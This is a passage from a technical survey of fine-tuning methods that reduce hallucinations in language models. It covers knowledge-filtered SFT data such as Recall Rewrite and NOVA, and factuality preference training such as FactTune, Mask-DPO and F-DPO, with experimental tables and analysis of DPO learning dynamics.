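For each of the other 39,853 claims, GPT-5 mini writes five questions that make sense without the original conversation. The base model answers every question twice. GPT-5 mini then labels each of the ten answers according to whether it entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. Let $e_j$ be the number of answers to question $j$ that entail the claim and $d_j$ the number that contradict it. The claim counts as known if

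$$\#\{j : e_j \ge 1\} \ge 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \#\{j : d_j \ge 1\} \le 2$$

At least two questions must therefore produce answers that state the claim, and at most two may produce answers that contradict it. The first condition guards against a question whose wording gives the answer away. The second allows for vague questions, which can have several correct answers.

By this rule, 79.4% of the claims that needed knowledge counted as known to the base model. In the last step, GPT-5 mini rewrites the answer without the unknown claims and keeps its structure and style. If too little is left, it substitutes a fixed refusal, which happened in 302 cases. The other edits were mostly light. The median rewritten answer kept 97% of its characters, and more than a third of the non-refusal answers lost no claims.

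Recall Rewrite tests whether the base model consistently recalls a claim, not whether the claim is true. One training answer correctly gave dark matter's share of the matter in the universe as about 85%. Recall Rewrite deleted the figure because the base model gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, all ten times. A false claim in a training answer can also survive if the base model consistently repeats the error.

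Some of the deletions were mistakes. One deleted claim was that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. All five questions asked for both the city and the year. Nine of the ten answers had the right year, but three questions each got one answer with the wrong city, which was enough to remove the claim. Of the 8,199 claims removed, 19.2% had no contradicting answers. They failed because too few answers matched them, sometimes only because the judge was strict about wording.

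### Three other ways to match the data to the model

UNIT-cut, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025, also deletes claims from the original answers, but it uses the base model's confidence to choose them. It computes the probability the model assigns to each claim in context and drops those below a threshold. This takes much less compute than asking questions, but a token's probability also depends on phrasing and position, so a familiar fact can score low if it is worded unusually.

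When a prompt calls for factual knowledge, FLAME replaces the original answer with one the base model writes after seeing a few similar examples. This assumes that the base model will use only what it learned in pretraining. Evidence Rewrite, from Becker and colleagues, adds a fact-check. The base model writes an answer and expands it, a checker compares each claim with Wikipedia passages, and another model writes the training answer from the supported claims.

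Becker and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on each version of the data with identical settings. They tested the resulting models on 500 biographies and on WildHalu, which asks about 500 real-world entities in areas such as computing, finance and geography. About half of the WildHalu entities have no Wikipedia page, so the checker used Google Search. In both tables, the score is FActScore with refusals counted as fully supported. Precision covers only the prompts the model answered.

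WildHalu:

| Training answers | Score | Precision | Supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (standard SFT) | 74.4 | 76.6% | 8,059 | 2 |
| Self-generated (FLAME) | 74.4 | 73.0% | 7,882 | 6 |
| Self-generated and checked (Evidence Rewrite) | 78.3 | 80.1% | 7,842 | 1 |
| Filtered by confidence (UNIT-cut) | 79.4 | 81.2% | 8,111 | 0 |
| Filtered by recall (Recall Rewrite) | 84.1 | 84.2% | 6,157 | 55 |

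Biographies:

| Training answers | Score | Precision | Supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (standard SFT) | 34.1 | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| Self-generated (FLAME) | 33.4 | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| Self-generated and checked (Evidence Rewrite) | 39.9 | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Filtered by confidence (UNIT-cut) | 43.1 | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Filtered by recall (Recall Rewrite) | 76.4 | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

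Training a base model on its own unchecked answers did not help, because some of those answers are wrong and the model learns to repeat the mistakes. Checking the claims improved precision on both tests, but on biographies it also reduced the number of supported claims by more than a quarter. The reduction was larger when the base model did not expand its first draft before the check.

UNIT-cut has the best result for anyone who wants a model that keeps answering. On biographies, its supported claims barely changed, while its unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 6,100, as calculated from the precision figures. Recall Rewrite reduced unsupported claims to about 2,000, but it also lost 2,500 supported ones. It had a similar but smaller effect on a second base model, OLMo 3 7B, where precision rose from 37.3% to 47.3% on biographies and from 77.9% to 82.7% on WildHalu.

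### Better answers or fewer answers?

Precision can still flatter a model that refuses the hard prompts. A better comparison uses only the prompts that both models answered, and Becker and colleagues report the average claims per answer on these:

| Prompts that both models answered | Standard SFT, true / false | Recall Rewrite, true / false |
|---|---|---|
| 444 from WildHalu | 17.1 / 4.5 | 13.8 / 2.6 |
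| 248 biographies | 14.7 / 15.6 | 10.3 / 8.0 |

On these 248 biographies, standard SFT had a precision of about 49%, compared with 36% over nearly all 500. Recall Rewrite reached about 56%. So roughly 12 points of the 20-point rise in precision came from no longer writing about obscure people, and 8 came from writing better biographies of the rest. On WildHalu, where refusals were rare, better answers account for about 5 points of the 7.6-point rise.

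Counting false claims gives a similar result. Recall Rewrite produced about 7,000 fewer false claims in the biographies, and nearly three quarters of that reduction came from the model refusing to answer. On WildHalu it produced about 1,300 fewer, and about two thirds of the reduction came from fewer false claims in the answers the model gave.

Those answers were shorter and lost true claims as well as false ones. On average, WildHalu answers lost 3.3 true claims and 1.9 false ones, while biographies lost 4.4 true claims and 7.6 false ones. The model did become somewhat more selective, because precision rose, and cutting claims at random would have left it unchanged.

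Some answers changed in substance. When asked about Monocle3, the standard model described an implant for treating Parkinson's disease. The Recall Rewrite model correctly described software for analyzing gene activity in single cells, so the base model must already have had this information. The Recall Rewrite model did worse on Glaceon, a Pokémon character. It wrongly gave Glaceon wings and made 15 false claims, compared with the standard model's 4. Across the 248 shared biographies, the Recall Rewrite model made fewer false claims than the standard model on 215 and more on 22.

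The refusals on biographies were mostly well placed. The standard SFT model had answered 248 of the 252 prompts that the Recall Rewrite model refused. In 224 of those answers, fewer than 40% of the claims were true, and only one of the 248 was mostly correct. On WildHalu, 8 of the 55 refusals replaced mostly correct answers, including one on the blood thinner Lovenox with 21 true claims and no false ones.

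The number of refusals depends heavily on the 302 refusals that GPT-5 mini wrote into the training set. When Becker and colleagues kept only 100 of them and left the claim filter unchanged, the model refused 66 biographies instead of 252. Its score dropped to 49.7 and its precision to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT-cut's 45.1%, and it made 2,989 supported claims, compared with UNIT-cut's 5,043. On WildHalu, its precision of 82.8% was still higher than UNIT-cut's, but it made about 2,100 fewer supported claims. Apart from the refusals, then, asking five questions per claim had little advantage over using a confidence threshold.

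A model can refuse often and still give more detailed answers when it does respond. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B refused to write 243 biographies, almost as many as the Recall Rewrite model, but made more than twice as many supported claims (6,100), at a precision of 60.5%. The source of its advantage is unclear because Alibaba has not released the training data and the model went through further training stages after SFT.

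Recall Rewrite only slightly reduced performance on other tasks. Its average score on four tests of coding, mathematics, instruction following and common misconceptions was 68.9, compared with 69.8 for standard SFT. The instruction-following score fell by 3.2 points, entirely because the model refused 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly requests for things such as jokes and poems. GPT-5 mini had added refusals of such requests to the training data, in some cases where it had removed no claims.

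### Varying only the share of known claims

The methods above differ in the knowledge their training answers require, but also in the answers' length and wording and the number of refusals. Becker and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled test. They kept the prompts fixed, along with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals, and varied which knowledge-dependent claims stayed in the answers. All of these claims were known to the base model in one run, half in another and none in a third.

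| Known share | Precision, WildHalu | Precision, biographies | Supported claims, biographies | Refusals, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

Training on known claims alone clearly gave the highest precision. This is the best evidence that matching the data to what the model already knows matters in realistic instruction data, not only in lists of trivia. But the runs with 50% and 0% known claims scored almost alike. Gekhman and colleagues had found harm roughly in proportion to the unknown facts learned, so the 50% run should have scored between the other two.

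One likely reason is that an open-ended answer contains many claims, so even when only half of them are unknown to the model, nearly every answer teaches it to go beyond what it can recall. The pattern of refusals fits this explanation. All three training sets contained the same 302 refusal examples, yet the model refused 214 biographies after the first run and only 13 and 4 after the others. The refusal examples seem to have worked only when the ordinary answers stayed within the model's knowledge.

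If this is right, removing half of the unknown claims from a dataset may achieve very little. But the test covers only one base model and one dataset, and the answers differed in length. They averaged 16.5 claims in the 100% run, 13.8 in the 50% run and 12.6 in the 0% run, because unknown claims are scarcer.

In the original training answers, about 79% of the knowledge-dependent claims were known, and standard SFT on them gave a precision of 36.0% on biographies and 76.6% on WildHalu. Yet the run without any known claims did better, by about 3 points on biographies and 2 points on WildHalu. Knowledge matching can't explain that gain. The shorter answers, the rewriting and the added refusals are the obvious candidates, and they may also account for some of Recall Rewrite's advantage over standard SFT.

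### Choosing familiar examples

Instead of editing answers, a developer can select whole examples that the base model finds familiar. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, call their version of this NOVA. The base model answers each training prompt ten times, and NOVA computes two numbers from the results:

$$F_{\text{ins}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma + \text{constant}, \qquad F_{\text{res}} = \frac{k}{10}$$

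$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the ten answers' internal representations, so $F_{\text{ins}}$ is large when the answers differ widely in meaning. For $F_{\text{res}}$, a small language model groups the answers that imply one another and finds the group that best matches the training answer; $k$ is the number of answers in that group. If seven of the ten answers agree with the training answer, $F_{\text{res}}$ is 0.7. The familiarity of an example is $F_{\text{res}}/F_{\text{ins}}$, which is high when the model's answers agree with one another and with the training answer.

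A separate model rates each example's quality. NOVA averages the two rankings and keeps the top few percent of the data. Si and colleagues applied it to Alpaca-GPT4, a dataset of about 52,000 instructions with answers by GPT-4, and trained LLaMA-3-8B on the selected examples. MT-Bench, in the last column, tests instruction following and is graded by GPT-4.

| Training | FActScore, biographies | MT-Bench |
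|---|---|---|
| SFT on all examples | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| SFT on 5%, chosen by NOVA's quality rating alone | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| SFT on 5%, chosen by Nuggets, an earlier quality filter | 47.2 | 66.2 |
| SFT on 5%, chosen by familiarity alone | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| SFT on 5%, chosen by both (NOVA) | 50.5 | 64.6 |
| SFT on all examples, then DPO on fact-checked pairs | 46.3 | 56.2 |
| SFT on all examples, then DPO on self-evaluated pairs | 47.2 | 53.1 |

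The full NOVA model answered every biography prompt and gave 33.8 facts per answer, compared with 32.0 for SFT on all the data. Refusals and shorter answers therefore do not explain its gain of 8.6 points. With LLaMA-3-70B, a much larger model, the gain was 7.2 points.

Not all of NOVA's gain comes from familiarity. Three earlier filters that ignore familiarity scored around 47 with the same amount of data. Every filter also did worse when it kept 10% of the examples instead of 5%, and worse again at 15%. NOVA fell from 50.5 to 48.1 and then 46.9. Perhaps a model that trains on fewer examples has less opportunity to absorb new facts, much as stopping early protected the models of Gekhman and colleagues. The main comparison does not include a run on a random 5% of the examples, which would have shown how much this matters. Familiarity adds about 3 points compared with the other quality filters,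 and about 7 compared with NOVA's own quality rating.

Selecting examples by familiarity alone gave the best FActScore and by far the worst MT-Bench result. Examples that a base model can already answer consistently tend to be simple, which may be why they teach it little about handling complex requests.

Data selection scored better than preference training on both measures, but these results don't settle the choice between the methods. Both DPO runs started from the model trained on all the data, which scored 41.9. Si and colleagues did not apply DPO to the NOVA model, a test that could have shown whether the gains add up.

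NOVA did less well when another group, Xu and colleagues, ran it on a different set of conversations with a different model rating quality. The average score across three factual tests rose from 74.0 to 74.4 on Qwen3-4B and from 73.0 to 74.9 on Qwen3-8B, but fell from 71.5 to 67.2 on Llama 3.1 8B. Those tests mostly measure whether a model uses a supplied text correctly, so the scores don't contradict the result on biographies, but they suggest that filtering for familiarity can weaken other skills. Llama's score for following instructions also fell, from 45.8 to 36.6.

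### Known facts at the end of training

All of these filters let some unknown facts through, and Dang and colleagues consider even a small number of these facts dangerous. Their method, KnownPatch, ends training with some known facts and does not depend on a perfect filter. The developer only has to find a modest number of examples that are clearly familiar to the model, which is far easier than sorting the whole set.

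Ending training with a portion of known facts equal to 5% of the data recovered much of the lost accuracy on the invented people. On real-world questions, 5% brought the model close to the accuracy of one trained only on known facts, and 20% made it slightly more accurate than that model. The same approach also helped in tasks that required reasoning from a fact.

Teaching the new facts in an extra round of pretraining before SFT was not a safe alternative. Dang and colleagues did this with question-and-answer texts in which all the birth years were new. Accuracy on birth years the model already knew was 56.0%, compared with 65.5% after the same training with known facts only. In a run with many more updates, accuracy was 1.9% with new facts and 41.9% with known facts only. Becker and colleagues recommend continued pretraining over SFT for adding knowledge. Their recommendation may be compatible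 with Dang and colleagues' results if the texts are varied prose and not a narrow set of questions, but neither group tested that.

The evidence for KnownPatch comes from short questions with a single correct answer. It is unknown whether the method would also stop a model from padding a biography with invented details, because a final batch of one-line answers contains no example of where a longer answer should stop.

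### Penalizing confidence in risky claims

PRISM changes mainly the loss. Xu and colleagues first have each training answer annotated with the passages that state facts and a risk score for each sentence. The score reflects how well supported the sentence is, and a sentence inherits the risk of earlier ones that it depends on. PRISM then adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_t r_t\,\big(-\log(1-p_t)\big)$$

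The sum runs over the $N$ tokens in factual passages. Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to the training token, $r_t$ is the risk, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The bracket is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 2.3 at 0.9, so the penalty is largest for confident predictions.

PRISM applies the penalty only where the training token is the model's first choice and would remain so after its probability $p_t$ shrinks to $(1-r_t)\,p_t$. This stops the method from promoting some other, arbitrary word. It also means that PRISM acts on doubtful claims but never on sentences that the annotation gives the maximum risk of 1, because their tokens' probabilities would shrink to zero and the tokens could not remain the first choice.

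The gains are small. The average of three factual tests rose from 74.01 to 74.49 on Qwen3-4B, from 72.98 to 75.73 on Qwen3-8B and from 71.47 to 72.91 on Llama 3.1 8B. The 0.48-point gain on Qwen3-4B may well be noise, because the average varied by similar amounts, without a clear trend, when Xu and colleagues changed $\lambda$. They report different values of $\lambda$ only for that model. A variant that kept the masking of factual passages but dropped the check on the model's own predictions scored 73.84, no better than ordinary SFT.

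Two of the three tests, PopQA and TriviaQA, gave the model five retrieved passages with every question. The third checked answers against a reference text. None measured how often the model makes things up when answering from memory, which Recall Rewrite and NOVA mainly aim to reduce. PRISM's risk score depends on how well a claim is supported, not on whether the base model has already learned it, so it would not penalize a well-documented fact that is new to the model.

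### Cost and scale

Recall Rewrite cost Becker and colleagues $43.98 in GPT-5 mini fees, or about 1.3 cents per training example. Writing the questions accounted for $27.64 of that. At the same rate, a million examples would cost about $12,700. The base model must also produce about 115 short answers per example. Because the method depends on what a particular model can recall, developers have to repeat the sampling, checking and rewriting for each new base model. Becker and colleagues think large instruction sets will need a cheaper test of knowledge. NOVA needs ten longer answers per example and no paid model, while UNIT-cut takes its confidence scores from the base model's probabilities.

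Training on more ordinary data did not achieve the same reduction in false claims. Becker and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on the Tülu 3 mixture, a far larger public instruction set, without filtering it for knowledge. The average on the four general tests rose from 69.8 to 74.2. Precision on WildHalu rose from 76.6% to 79.1%, but precision on biographies was 34.4%, slightly below the 36.0% from the small set. The Tülu 3 model's biographies contained about as many supported claims as the Recall Rewrite model's (2,689 against 2,561), but about 5,100 false claims instead of 2,000. It refused to write about only one person, compared with 252 for the Recall Rewrite model.

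## How does preference training on factual accuracy work?

Preference training on factual accuracy ranks answers the model has already written and trains it to favor the more accurate ones, whereas filtering a supervised set controls which claims the model imitates. Tian and colleagues described the basic preference-training method in 2023. Later methods mostly change how the pairs of answers are chosen or how the loss uses them.

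### From sampled answers to preference pairs

The recipe, which later papers call FactTune, needs only prompts. The model writes several different answers to each prompt, and a scorer rates how truthful each one is. Any two answers to the same prompt with unequal scores form a pair, and the higher-scoring one is marked as preferred. The developer first runs SFT on all the sampled answers and then DPO on the pairs.

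Tian and colleagues tried two scoring methods. The first, FActScore, checks each claim against Wikipedia. The second uses no outside source. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as what instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and the base model Llama-1 7B answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest matching group, so 15 matching answers give 0.75. As described, the score doesn't depend on whether the most common answer matches the claim. It therefore favors responses that keep to subjects on which the model answers consistently, even if those answers are wrong.

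The training data covered biographies of 296 well-known people, and the test data covered 59 others. Each person had ten biographies, which gave up to 45 pairs of biographies per person. The medical data covered 150 conditions for training and 50 for testing, with six questions per condition and six answers per question. The table shows the average number of claims per answer for models built on Llama-2 7B.

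| Model | Biographies, true / false | Share true | Medical, true / false | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| SFT on all sampled answers | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| SFT, then DPO on FActScore pairs | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
| SFT, then DPO on confidence pairs | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |

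In the best-known comparison, training with DPO on FActScore pairs gave error rates 58% lower than those of Llama-2-chat, Meta's assistant, on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. But Llama-2-chat was trained on different data for different purposes, so these figures don't isolate the effect of DPO.

The SFT model is a fairer baseline because it shares the DPO model's base model and sampled answers. DPO reduced the error rate relative to SFT by 65% on biographies and by about 40% on medical questions. With the older Llama-1 7B, the reductions were 56% and 21%. Some of this gain may come from the fact-checker's ranking, which only the DPO run used. The Llama-2 model's biographies also gained about five true claims, so the model did more than drop doubtful ones.

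Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to select the preference pairs and to measure the result, which could have inflated the gains. They therefore had people check answers from the Llama-1 models against Wikipedia. In these human checks, accuracy rose from 58.2% to 84.6% on biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% on medical questions, so the improvement is real. The style of the answers also changed. GPT-4 judged the DPO model less conversational than the SFT model in 77.5% of 40 comparisons, and some biographies no longer followed chronological order.

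The confidence scorer was less reliable. On medical questions with Llama-1, it raised the share of true claims only from 63.0% to 64.2%, and the number of false claims per answer went up slightly.

### Rewarding sentences instead of whole answers

DPO treats each answer as a unit. The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its sentences, so an update raises the probability of every sentence in the preferred answer and lowers it for every sentence in the rejected one. If the preferred biography has eight true sentences and two false ones, and the rejected biography has five of each, the update promotes two false sentences and suppresses five true ones.

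If a false date appears equally often in preferred and rejected biographies, the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel out over many pairs. But an error that usually appears in otherwise accurate answers will keep gaining probability.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, removed these mistaken signals. A checking model called ANAH-v2 labels each sentence, with $a_i = 0$ for a correct sentence and $a_i = 1$ for one with a hallucination. The method pairs the sampled answer that has the highest share of correct sentences with the one that has the lowest. It then replaces the two log ratios in the DPO loss with partial sums:

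$$M_w = \sum_{i:\,a_i = 0} \log \rho(s_i), \qquad M_l = \sum_{j:\,a_j = 1} \log \rho(s_j)$$

The first sum covers the preferred answer and the second covers the rejected one. $\rho(s)$ is the probability ratio from the DPO loss, computed for sentence $s$ given the text before it. In the example above, the update would now promote only the eight true sentences and suppress only the five false ones.

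Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 8,046 questions about 2,682 topics. They tested it on 177 questions about other topics and on 183 biographies.

| Training | ANAH-v2 score, test questions | FActScore, test questions | FActScore, biographies | True / false claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 19.4% | 30.3% | 16.8 / 31.6 |
| FactTune | 56.8% | 22.7% | 38.0% | 15.9 / 24.0 |
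| DPO on ANAH-v2 pairs, no mask | 68.4% | 23.4% | – | – |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% | 39.4% | 12.2 / 15.2 |

Masking improved on ordinary DPO by 9 points when measured by ANAH-v2, but ANAH-v2 had also labelled the training data. When measured by FActScore, masking added only 2 points, and the total gain over the original model was 6 points instead of 28. The four models rank in the same order on both measures, which supports the claim that masking helps, though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

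On biographies, Mask-DPO halved the number of false claims but also lost more than a quarter of the true ones. FactTune kept nearly all the true claims, and its precision was only 1.4 points lower. A user who wants information might well prefer FactTune's biographies.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a still finer signal, in online reinforcement learning instead of DPO. The model writes its answer as a list of $N$ claims, each with a stated confidence, and earns

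$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - \epsilon)$$

where $z_k$ is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a false one, and $\epsilon$ is a fixed cost per claim. If $\epsilon$ were 0.3, each true claim would add 0.7 and each false one would subtract 0.3. An answer that breaks the format or fails a check such as relevance gets −1. Unlike a reward for precision, this sum increases with every additional true claim. The method applies the reward only to the words that state claims, so that it does not disturb the confidence estimates learned in an earlier stage.

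### Correcting preferences that favor false answers

FactTune and Mask-DPO build their pairs from fact-checks alone. Most preference data instead records which answer a person or a model rated higher, and a confident false answer can be rated above a correct one. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a polished answer that names Sydney as Australia's capital beating a plain "Canberra". Their method, F-DPO, corrects such pairs.

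Each answer gets a label $h$, which is 0 if it is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. If the preferred answer is false and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. It then adds a margin to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l) - \lambda\,(h_l - h_w)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

After the swaps, $h_l - h_w$ is 1 when only the rejected answer is false, and 0 otherwise. The margin therefore affects only pairs that contrast a factual answer with a false one.

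In ordinary DPO, the updates shrink once the model has separated the two answers. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log ratios differ by 30, the weight on the update is about 0.05. In F-DPO with $\lambda = 100$, the value that Chaduvula and colleagues recommend, the weight at the same point is still above 0.99, so training keeps pushing factual and false answers apart long after ordinary DPO would have almost stopped.

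The training pairs came from Skywork, a public preference collection. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled the answers, and a language model wrote false versions of correct ones. The final set had 45,000 pairs: 20,000 with one factual and one false answer, 15,000 with two factual answers and 10,000 with two false ones. Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven open models and had GPT-4o-mini rate their answers to held-out prompts on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows what they call the hallucination rate, the share of answers rated below 5.

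| Model | Before | DPO | DPO with swapped labels | Margin without swaps | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | – | – | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |
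| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | – | – | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO on the uncorrected preferences made five of the seven models worse. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on every model, though Gemma-2-2B still ended up worse than before training. Swapping labels mostly reversed the harm. For example, it returned Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B to about their original rates. The margin accounted for more of the gain than the swaps on four of the five models tested, but on Gemma-2-9B the swaps accounted for all of it.

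Chaduvula and colleagues also tried dropping the pairs in which both answers were false. The hallucination rate rose for three models and fell for two, so it is unclear whether those pairs help. Qwen2.5-14B had the same hallucination rate (1.2%) when trained on half of the data as when trained on all of it, but the rate was 5.0% when it was trained on a quarter.

### Are the synthetic false answers too easy?

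Another model created the false answers by rewriting correct ones to include two or three subtle errors. The two answers in each pair differ mainly in their facts, so even comparing whole answers targets the errors, much as a mask would. But the model in training may never have been likely to make these invented errors. It could learn to reject altered versions of facts it knows well without becoming more careful about the obscure facts it tends to get wrong.

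In the main test, models wrote their own answers, so the gains in the table can't come merely from recognizing synthetic errors. However, GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results, without consulting a source. Its scores correlated well with human ratings on a sample ($r = 0.8$), but they didn't measure factual accuracy alone. In one published example, it gave a factuality score of 1 to an answer that went along with a request to break an agency's encryption, and 9 to one that refused.

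The gains mostly disappeared on AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 everyday requests. F-DPO lowered the hallucination rate of four models and raised it for three, compared with the original versions. Most changes were about a percentage point or less. Qwen3-8B's rate, which fell fivefold on the main test, rose from 1.7% to 3.0%.

Most of the models started at around 2% on AlpacaEval, which left little room for improvement. Oddly, before any training, Qwen3-8B had a rate of 42.4% on the main test but 1.7% on AlpacaEval. The judge also rated 49.2% of its answers on the main test as unhelpful or incomplete, so some of its large gain may come from fixing poor answers in general.

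F-DPO did better on the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, where a model scores by giving the true option a higher probability than the false ones. Qwen2.5-14B's score rose from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2% and SFT on factual answers lowered it to 39.3%. But the test requires telling a true statement from a plausible false one, which is very close to the training task. Together, these results suggest that the synthetic pairs make the problem easier than it is in ordinary use, where the model has to avoid its own mistakes.

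### When the preferred answer also becomes less likely

DPO can make even the preferred answer less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. Raheja and Pochhi attribute this to the logarithms in the loss, which change faster at small values. Once the preferred answer is more probable than the rejected one, lowering the rejected answer's probability reduces the loss more than raising the preferred answer's probability by the same amount.

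In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied where the lost probability goes. Their simplest experiment used a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" replaced it. They call the first kind of displacement catastrophic and the second benign.

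Their analysis explains how the opposite word can win. A small DPO update changes the log probability of any third word $z$, up to a term that is the same for all such words, in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle$$

where $W_z$ is the vector for $z$ in the model's output layer. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes much of the negative meaning they share. The remainder can point toward an unrelated word, or toward "Yes".

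Razin and colleagues found a similar effect with full-length answers. When they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so training mostly taught the model to prefer one refusal over another. Filtering the data to the 5% of pairs whose answers had the least similar internal representations prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.

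Factual pairs could carry the same risk, since two biographies of one person by the same model have much in common, and F-DPO's synthetic pairs are nearly identical. However, Razin and colleagues found that similarity in the model's internal representations predicted displacement, while overlap in wording did not. They tested refusals and general preference data, not factual pairs, so the danger for facts is plausible but unproven. *ACPO* (2026) reports that in models that read images, displacement can suppress correct descriptions that appear in both answers.

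Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe what they call the squeezing effect. When training pushes down one option, most of the freed probability goes to whichever other option was already the most likely. Suppose a model is choosing a composer's birth year, and the rejected answer says 1877. One large downward step, calculated here with a step size of 1, has this effect:

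| Birth year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1874 (wrong) | 60% | 71% |
| 1875 (right) | 25% | 21% |
| 1876 (wrong) | 10% | 7% |
| 1877 (wrong, rejected) | 5% | 1% |

The step raises the score of every other year in proportion to its current probability, so 1874 gains the most. Once the probabilities are rescaled to total 100%, the right answer is less likely than before, even though training targeted only a wrong one.

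The table leaves out the other half of a DPO update, which raises the probability of the preferred answer. At the word where the two answers first differ, this upward push can offset the squeezing. After that word, the texts differ, so nothing directly offsets the downward push on the rejected answer. For facts, this probably makes the model more confident in its strongest guess, which helps if the guess is right but entrenches the error if the guess is a common misconception.

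Squeezing is worst when the rejected answer was already improbable, as text written by another model often is. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) calls such answers "easy negatives". The risk of squeezing is another reason to be wary of synthetic errors. FactTune and Mask-DPO avoid much of this problem by sampling both the preferred and rejected answers from the model being trained. When Gu and colleagues used answers from a different model, InternLM2-7B, the ANAH-v2 score reached only 59.4%, compared with 77.5% when they used answers from the model being trained.

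Lowering the probability of rejected answers may still be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated this half of the DPO update from the half that raises the probability of preferred answers. Raising preferred answers had most of the effect on familiar kinds of prompts. Lowering rejected answers mattered more on unfamiliar prompts late in training, and may help explain why DPO generalizes better than SFT.

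### Reweighting known answers and supplying new facts

In principle, preference training reweights answers that the model can already give. The exact solution to the problem that DPO approximates is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\cdot\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. An answer with zero probability stays at zero.

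Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, the right one earns 0.3 more reward, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training then raises the odds of the right answer by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. A model that gave the right answer 20% of the time before training will give it 83% of the time afterward, but a model that gave it 0.1% of the time will give it only 2% of the time.

Sampling also limits this training, because a preference pair can favor the right answer only if at least one sample contains it. With ten samples per prompt, an answer that the model gives 20% of the time will appear at least once in 89% of cases, while one that it gives 0.1% of the time will appear in only 1%.

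The experiments are largely consistent with this explanation. Tian and colleagues tested the model on people who were not in the training set, so it must have learned a general tendency, not new facts about the training subjects. The confidence scorer is stronger evidence. It used no reference text, yet raised the share of true claims in Llama-2 biographies from 70.1% to 84.6%, about three quarters of the gain from checking claims against Wikipedia. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without telling the model which claims were true.

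Gu and colleagues disagree that factual training only changes how likely the model is to give each answer. They sampled up to 256 answers per question from the model before and after Mask-DPO, and scored only the best one:

| Samples per question | Before | After Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 70.7% |
| 16 | 73.4% | 89.8% |
| 256 | 81.0% | 94.1% |

They argued that if training only made good answers more frequent, the original model should catch up given enough attempts. A gap remained, so they concluded that training had changed the model's internal knowledge.

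But the gap shrank from 23 points to 13, and the original model's best of 16 answers beat the trained model's single answer. The remaining gap is weak evidence that training added knowledge, because reweighting can also explain it. For example, if each answer has ten independent sentences and training raises the chance that each is true from 50% to 70% without adding knowledge, the best of 256 answers would average about 92% true sentences before training and almost 100% after.

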